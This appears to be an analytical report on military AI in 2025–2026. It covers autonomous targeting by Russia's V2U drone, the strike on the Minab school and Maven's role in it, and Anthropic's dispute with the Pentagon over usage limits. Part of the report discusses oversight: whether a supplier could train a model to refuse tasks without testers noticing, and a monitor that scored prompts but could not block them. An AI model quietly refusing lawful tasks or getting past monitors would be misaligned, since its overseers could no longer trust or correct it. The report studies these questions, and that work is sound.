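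The most detailed account of the V2U's behaviour is from May 2025, when seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then made coordinated attacks. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets autonomously as a group. However, V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so pilots might have directed some or all of the attack. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

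The evidence about the code is more direct. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that finds and classifies objects in images. That would let it search an area for vehicles, which a drone with fixed coordinates would not need to do. www1.ru's *The latest kamikaze drone with an American Nvidia Jetson Orin processor* (2025) quotes a Russian military commentator who also describes the V2U as able to find a target, determine its type and decide to attack. Russia has a motive to advertise such a weapon, and Ukraine has a motive to portray it as dangerous, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the V2U can do this.

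The combined evidence makes it likely that recent V2Us are autonomous weapons by the American definition, and the CSIS study's summary also uses the word "likely". Ukrainian specialists have recovered some of the software. If they bench-tested it with recorded video and published which targets it selected, they could measure much of what is now inferred.

A V2U that can choose a target may still choose the wrong one. Calibre Defence points out that software can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easily because they look unlike anything else near the front. But both armies move many of their troops in civilian vehicles, and a V2U would struggle to tell a van carrying soldiers from one carrying villagers unless it saw people in uniform climb in. There is no public record of how many V2Us Russia has launched, how many found a target by themselves, or what they hit.

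### Rules for drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons and take precautions in attack. Neither has adopted a public equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. When CSIS studied Ukraine, the country had no formal definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons in law or policy, and its forces used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. An official who wanted to restrict autonomous weapons would first have had to decide which drones the restriction covered.

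In March 2026, Russia published a draft law on civilian and commercial AI that explicitly exempts defence and security and would take effect in September 2027 if adopted. In the few months between the appearance of the V2U with a modem and the version without one, the expert group in Geneva met for a few days and produced no binding rule. Russian developers tend to try designs in combat first, and the state pays for mass production of those that work. Developers can learn from combat whether a drone gets through jamming, but a drone that destroys a civilian van may transmit nothing back, leaving them unaware of the mistake.

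Existing law could still distinguish between uses of the same V2U. If Russian forces sent it over an empty stretch of the front and limited it to tanks, the attack might be lawful. If they set it to attack vehicles in general and sent it over a road that villagers use, it would probably be indiscriminate. An investigator would need the drone's target settings as well as its wreckage to establish which had happened.

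## The Iran war of 2026 and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American commanders used the Maven Smart System to choose and organise their attacks. That morning a missile, almost certainly American, hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but journalists have worked out much of how the school came to be on a target list, tracing the target's history back more than ten years. Nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to do the same for a name on Lavender's list.

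### How Maven works

Maven brings together on one screen information that officers once had to look up separately. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, lists radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications among its inputs. Maven also draws on databases of fixed sites. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a Guardian report reposted by Reader Supported News, cites a former senior defence official as saying that specialists designate buildings for these databases years in advance, with layers of oversight, but may not review a building again until someone considers striking it.

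The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* and a March talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which Klare reports, together describe roughly this sequence:

1. Maven suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance.
2. It identifies the unit best placed to attack each one and drafts courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
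3. Legal advisers review the target and a commander approves it, usually a three-star general or admiral.
4. After the strike, Maven processes the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true of Minab, since a person could have approved the school as a target believing it was a naval building.

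Accounts of what the language model Claude did inside Maven range from clerical work to something close to targeting. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude quickly scans and summarises documents, and that language models are a long way from making targeting decisions. Klare reports that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them. According to Air Force Times, Claude also drafts legal justifications for strikes. Even summarising documents could affect decisions, because an officer who reads only a summary does not see what the model left out.

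The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times puts the number lower, reporting that the software generated "hundreds" of coordinates on a day when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If the lower figure is right, many of the targets must have come from elsewhere, presumably lists that analysts had prepared earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

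### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single commander approving 1,000 targets one at a time in that period, without sleeping, would have had about 86 seconds for each.

That figure is a poor measure of how long anyone spent on a target, because armed forces divide the work among teams and do much of it in advance. If 20 teams had shared the 1,000 targets that day, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. If the same teams had started a week earlier and worked ten hours a day, they would have had 84 minutes per target. The numbers of teams and days are invented, but preparation on something like this scale did take place. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before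 the war.

The later slowdown in strikes also suggests that prepared targets made the first day's pace possible. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. If American forces struck 1,000 on the first day, they averaged about 410 a day over the next 11 days and about 290 a day over the following 26. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Software alone would not explain the slowdown, since Maven presumably worked as fast in April as in February.

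An average also hides differences between targets. Officers might have had minutes to decide on a missile launcher that appeared that afternoon, whereas the military had held a record of the Minab site for years. For a fixed site, how long the final approval took matters less than when somebody last compared the record with a recent picture.

### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). A 2013 satellite image shows the building and the rest of the compound inside one perimeter. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the Iranians removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard. The school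 also had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

American officials have described the site differently. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which made the investigation "complex". The naval compound next door was a lawful target, and the Washington Post notes that the school may still have had ties to the IRGC navy. But whatever its location or ties, the school would be a military objective only if it contributed to military action itself, and there is no public evidence that it did.

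### The record that nobody corrected

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main American target database. Each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. For the Minab site, that was probably the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff, according to a person who described the process to the Washington Post. The record still listed the building as military. One of the Post's sources said that officials had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

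At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Kaine's office (2026) also refers to public reports of the 2019 warning.

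The disconnected tool was part of a wider problem. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. A military that can add a new language model to Maven may still need an analyst to retype a finding from one system into another.

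In the last weeks before the war, senior Pentagon officials pressed their subordinates for targets, and planners added hundreds of locations. According to a CNN report of 7 July, based on three sources and summarised in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), analysts did not have time to update every record, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that directly threatened American forces. That order was sensible, but it left some fixed sites with ten-year-old records.

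Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. A commander who read such a warning would have learned that the record was old, but not that the building was a school. The 2019 note identifying it as a school was in a different system.

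Officers had other chances to catch the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM requested it. Albergotti's sources describe another review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when reviewers who see something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. A reviewer who had only the old image might have seen nothing odd and so never asked for the comparison that would have revealed the school.

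### The morning of the strike

CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that CENTCOM created the coordinates from outdated DIA information. One of Reuters' (2026) sources also said the officials who prepared the strike appeared to have used old intelligence. So the school was probably the intended point of impact, in which case a more accurate missile would not have saved it.

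Eight munitions experts who reviewed video for the Washington Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them. Just Security puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. and describes three hits. It reports that after the first hit, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile then struck that room.

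A father who spoke to the Post remembered a different order of events. He said he had received a call to collect his two sons and was waiting outside at about 11:20 when the first missile hit. The next two blasts followed five or ten seconds later. A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview, but he had little obvious reason to shorten the interval. Nobody could have reconsidered the second missile after seeing the result of the first if only seconds separated them, but somebody might have if there was time to shelter children and call their parents.

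Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, writes Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation had begun. Published death tolls still vary:

| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Reuters |
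| 156, including 120 children | Not stated | O'Connor |
| At least 165 | Not stated | Michigan Public |
| At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 | UN and Iranian officials | Air Force Times |
| At least 175 | Iranian state media | Washington Post |
| More than 175 children and teachers | Iranian officials | Stewart and Ali |
| 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Iranian state media | Cohen |

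Some of the variation may arise because reports give 168 both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed. Even the lower figures would make this one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades.

### Competing explanations

People have blamed the strike on AI, human error, old data and haste. These explanations overlap but would lead to different remedies. For example, better software would not help much if commanders ignored its warnings, nor would more time help if analysts spent it looking at the same outdated image.

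| Explanation | Who has put it forward | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI error | Critics of the campaign | Logs showing that Maven added the building, raised its priority or hid a warning |
| Human error | Officials quoted by the New York Times and former officers quoted by Semafor | Records showing that someone had the right information, or a duty to look for it, and did not act |
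| Stale data | Sources briefed on the preliminary inquiry | The same staff and software rejecting the building when they have a current image |
| Too little time | Three people who spoke to CNN | Time stamps showing that officers skipped checks they normally made |

AI error is the explanation with the weakest support so far. The New York Times reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". The building had been in the military's files since long before Claude was added to Maven. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that they would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list. Maven's much-quoted accuracy of 60 per cent is not relevant, because it measures how well the system recognises objects in images, not how well it checks whether old records are still correct.

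But Albergotti goes too far in writing, less than three weeks after the strike, that the speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong". Investigators had not finished, and software can contribute to a mistake that began elsewhere. Just Security suggests that a system like Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer might ask for a new photograph after seeing a ten-year-old entry in a paper file, but assume the same entry had just been checked if it appeared on a screen with coordinates, a priority and a recommended missile. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab, and only Maven's logs and the officers' testimony could settle it.

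Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Washington Post in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Nothing publicly known contradicts this statement, but the evidence that could contradict it is classified.

More direct evidence supports haste as an explanation. CNN's sources said officers bypassed warnings because they were in a hurry, and Harici reports that the accelerated timetable led analysts to leave fixed facilities until later. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Post that checks become more important as the pace of a war and the pressure for targets increase. But haste cannot explain why the record was wrong to begin with. Analysts had about ten years of peacetime to correct it, and looked at the building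 several times. Shanahan called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts.

In the most plausible account, the error came from an old record, it persisted because databases were poorly connected, and the rush to war removed the checks that might have caught it. It is still unknown whether Maven made the error harder to notice.

Investigators could test this account by giving reviewers a set of similar sites, some of which had changed use. They would vary whether the reviewers had current images, how long they had for each site, and whether the record appeared in Maven or in an ordinary file. If reviewers caught the changes whenever they had current images, even when they had little time, stale data would be the main problem. If they missed more changes in Maven than in ordinary files, the software would be part of the problem too.

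Some experts think more automation would have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have prevented it, and targeting specialists told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies. Such a check would be cheap and probably worth adding. But the databases already had warnings, and commanders reportedly ignored them. An extra alert would help only if a strike could not go ahead until someone had dealt with it.

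### Questions from Congress

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar letter days earlier. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report, according to the Associated Press article *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat.

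The Pentagon has usually said that the investigation is continuing. President Trump first suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the missile. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might explain the strike, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. Hegseth has said that American forces never target civilians.

Cohen's account suggests that the military learned much about the strike early. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM then held on to it. By early July, commanders had still not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence. Sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years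 and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

The second part of that reply is credible, given the history of the database. But it does not explain why CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews while other commanders were still launching strikes. Secrecy seems to have kept useful lessons from people in the armed forces as well as the public.

On 15 October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Five days later Hegseth said they would come out "when the time comes" (RIA Novosti, *Хегсет*, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November. According to O'Connor, the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

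### The duty to verify the target

Just Security finds the Minab strike "difficult to reconcile" with the customary duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The building did not move, American satellites could photograph it, and its conversion was visible in commercial images. The failure to verify would itself be a violation, in addition to the attack on a civilian object.

A defender of the commanders could answer that the law judges them on the information they had. The United States regards an attack as lawful if the commander reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. An official database listed the building as military, lawyers would have seen the same entry, and a naval base stood next door. If officers thought the building was unoccupied, their estimate of civilian harm would also have looked acceptable.

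The reported warnings weaken this defence, because it is harder to call reliance on a record reasonable when the database carries a notice to update the record first. Shortage of time is also a weak excuse, since the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack and could have struck a fixed building later. Commanders might reply that a surprise opening strike protects their own forces. That is a good reason to attack missile launchers immediately, but a much weaker reason to attack a low-priority building before anyone has looked at a new image of it.

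Lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime. According to an analysis in Just Security, the known facts fall well short of the required intent because nobody in the chain of approval appears to have known that the building was a school. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that the failures were so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. The reported warnings support Bo's argument somewhat, but a commander can know that a file is old without suspecting that the building it describes is a school. The Just Security analysis presents dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge. That charge would require only that a service member knew or should have known of a duty and negligently failed to perform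 it.

Bo points out that planners can choose which datasets a system like Maven uses, and that the system can flag old data and prompt further checks. If officers configured Maven to accept old records without prompting further checks, that choice could itself breach the duty to take precautions. The choice would also give investigators something specific to look for, though Bo expects AI to make most investigations harder.

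### One strike among 13,000 targets

The Minab strike shows that a fixed site can change use while its record stays the same, and that the outdated record can pass through the system uncorrected and result in a missile strike. One case cannot show how often this happens. The White House maintained that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, but news organisations documented damage to other civilian facilities. A strike that kills scores of children next to a naval base draws investigators from around the world, but a missile strike that destroys an empty clinic may never be investigated.

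An audit could estimate the missing error rate. If independent reviewers checked a random sample of 500 of the 13,000 targets and found that five had been civilian, that would suggest an error rate of 1 per cent, or about 130 wrong targets, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 300. The audit could also compare error rates between targets based on old records and those based on updated ones, and between targets proposed by Maven and those proposed by people.

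It would be harder to determine whether officers without Maven would have done better. American forces made similar mistakes before they had such software, including the 1991 bombing of a shelter in Iraq that killed more than 400 civilians. With slower tools, CENTCOM might have struck fewer sites on the first day, and analysts might have reviewed the Minab record before the strike. But the school might also have stayed on a printed target list and been hit anyway.

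Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such errors often begin with assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing procedures. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, which matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. The Pentagon had reportedly cut CENTCOM's civilian casualty team from ten people to one by the time the deaths at the school had to be counted.

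## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran war began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on the military's use of the model. The Pentagon complained that these limits were stricter than the law, so the company was imposing rules that the government had not written. American commanders kept using Claude inside Maven after the order because it gave the Pentagon six months to replace the model.

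### The two exclusions

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin quotes both sides' emails. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's military terms were already looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Those prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

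The second prohibition apparently did not cover decision aids. Claude could help rank targets as long as a commander approved them, so the prohibition would not have prevented its use in planning a strike like the one on Minab.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. American law and Directive 3000.09 both allow autonomous weapons, so the new wording permitted the use Anthropic most wanted to exclude.

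### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

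Trump announced his ban the next afternoon. A little over an hour later Hegseth went further, writing that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even outside defence. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower, covering products used in sensitive government systems. It rested largely on a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. In it, Michael called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

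Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them.

### The Pentagon's case

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A defence official later told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

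There is also a practical argument that someone has to interpret a prohibition in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer with a swarm of drones approaching the base cannot wait for a supplier's decision. But a prohibition without exceptions might be worse for that officer, so any supplier that sets such a limit must either refuse all exceptions or take part in military decisions.

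The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

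In the lawsuit, Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Michael warned on 17 March that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but his declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions.

It is harder to dismiss the risk that Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to refuse certain tasks and that the Pentagon's testers might not notice. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, but the military will want newer models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit remarked at a May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers said AI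 models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it would hardware.

But this argument applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The argument also helps Anthropic's case, because if testers cannot tell whether a model will refuse a lawful order, they will also struggle to establish that it can safely choose targets.

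### Anthropic's case

Amodei said publicly that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) likewise reads the emails as a dispute about safeguards rather than access.

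Language models have given inconsistent answers to easy questions and in simulated crises, which supports the claim about reliability. But none of those answers came from tests of Claude in a weapon, and only Anthropic or the Pentagon could publish the results of such tests.

Anthropic's argument is about today's technology, which implies that the prohibition should end when the technology improves. Anthropic would decide when that had happened, although it would have a commercial interest in the answer. The Pentagon could reply that its senior review exists to judge whether a particular weapon is reliable enough. It could add that reviewers can examine a narrow use that a blanket prohibition would rule out, such as intercepting drones over open water. Hegseth weakened that reply by halving the staff of the office that evaluates weapons tests.

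Anthropic's objection on surveillance was mainly to the law. It argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, and that legislators had not foreseen this when they wrote the current laws. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read together, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. This instance of the pacing problem weakens the Pentagon's assurance that lawful use is enough, though it does not establish that a company should fill the gap in the law.

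Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides agreed that the department could stop buying Claude, so neither court had to decide that question. The lawsuits concerned the additional measures against the company.

### Two statutes and two rulings

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |
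| Statute | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a system, with or without bad motives |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Advance notice | The government had to give it | Urgency justified notice afterwards |
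| Effect | Sets aside the designation and Hegseth's wider ban | Leaves the exclusion in force |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Much of her evidence was that officials had acted inconsistently. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a threat, Michael kept negotiating after writing his memo, and officials later discussed using the company's newer model, Mythos. It is hard to believe that officials who acted this way seriously expected sabotage.

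Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that a company can manipulate a product with noble intentions. Because Anthropic shapes each new version through training, it could deny the military a function the military wanted. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The statutes' different wording does not explain why the two courts also disagreed about the government's motive.

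Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the statute, as the court reads it, "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's warning follows fairly directly from the majority's definition. Under that definition, a supplier that openly enforces a limit on use risks exclusion under a law that also covers sabotage.

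On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to be public as of 5 December, so the exclusion under the 2018 act still stands.

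Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not go back to Claude. Lin's ruling does not require the department to use it, and Michael said in June that the move to other systems was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the trust of its largest government customer, so his description is weak evidence of how the safeguard works.

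Less is public about the terms for Google and for xAI, which makes the Grok models. Both have models on GenAI.mil, as OpenAI does, and the Pentagon had told Anthropic it must accept all lawful uses to join that portal. Hegseth's January order then extended the requirement to every AI contract, so all three companies have presumably accepted it. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, though, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

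A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" can still seek further promises about surveillance or weapons, but it would have trouble enforcing them on a classified network. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. The military version had a monitor that assigned risk scores to prompts, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The district court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if the Pentagon, a contractor or a whistleblower reported it. Microsoft had the same problem with the Israeli military.

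A supplier could instead train its model to refuse prohibited requests, or install a filter inside the network. Either could work without the company seeing any prompts, so OpenAI's safety layer may be stronger than a written promise if it can block requests. But software usually processes only one step of a task. A request to check whether two pictures show the same truck does not show whether an analyst will read the answer or an armed drone will act on it. Mass surveillance can likewise consist of many ordinary searches. Refusals also create the unpredictability the Pentagon objects to.

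### The contract clauses in NSPM-11

In June, while the lawsuits were pending, President Trump set a general policy on suppliers' control over AI systems in NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) quotes two provisions. Agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a national security AI system. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

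The obvious justification for the first provision is that soldiers should not depend on a targeting system that a company can turn off during a battle. But under the provision, a supplier that discovered its model was misidentifying clinics could not disable the faulty function itself and would have to persuade the Pentagon to act.

The provision's wording concerns what a supplier is able to do. Anthropic could not disable or alter a deployed model, so Claude might have met the requirement despite the two prohibitions in Anthropic's contract. However, officials could argue that a company prevents a use if it can sue over it.

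The second provision lets agencies end contracts "for default or for convenience". The government can end a contract for convenience without alleging a breach, and usually pays the contractor's costs so far. Default means that the contractor failed to perform, which can make it liable for the extra cost of a replacement. One refusal to sign a new term would not obviously be a repeated pattern of conduct. Crowell & Moring nonetheless reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier's lawyers would probably give the same warning, which could discourage the supplier from setting limits even if no agency ever used the provision.

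### Contract terms as a form of rule

Contract terms have a clear advantage in speed over the other rules for military AI. Anthropic's prohibitions applied as soon as the Pentagon's suppliers agreed to them, whereas the Geneva talks have produced no binding rule in thirteen years. A developer also knows things about its model that diplomats and legislators do not, such as which tasks it fails in testing. That knowledge is most useful for setting narrow technical limits, for example a warning not to rely on a model to identify people in poor light.

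It gives a company much less authority over political questions, such as how much surveillance a country should tolerate. Nobody elected Amodei, and foreign civilians, who might benefit most from a limit on autonomous weapons, had no part in the contract and probably could not enforce it. The Pentagon's appeal to elected government is also incomplete, because Congress has not yet decided how far the military may use autonomous weapons. In practice, "any lawful use" leaves most of that decision to the department.

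Contract terms are also easy to change. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions in a few months of negotiation, and a new chief executive or a shortage of money could lead it to drop the remaining two.

The greatest weakness of a supplier's terms is that they do not bind its rivals. If four companies can do the work and three accept any lawful use, the fourth company's refusal affects who gets the contract but not what the military does. Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The suppliers therefore face much the same dilemma as the two states in the weapons game. A supplier has more influence if its model is clearly better or hard to replace, but only until a competitor catches up or the customer finishes switching to another supplier. That influence may be why officials kept negotiating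 with Anthropic in March.

A statute would not have these weaknesses, and the Senate's defence bill includes some similar limits. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. Those rules would apply whichever company supplied the model. But the bill would allow autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's review, so Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare would remain stricter than the law even if Congress enacted the bill in full.
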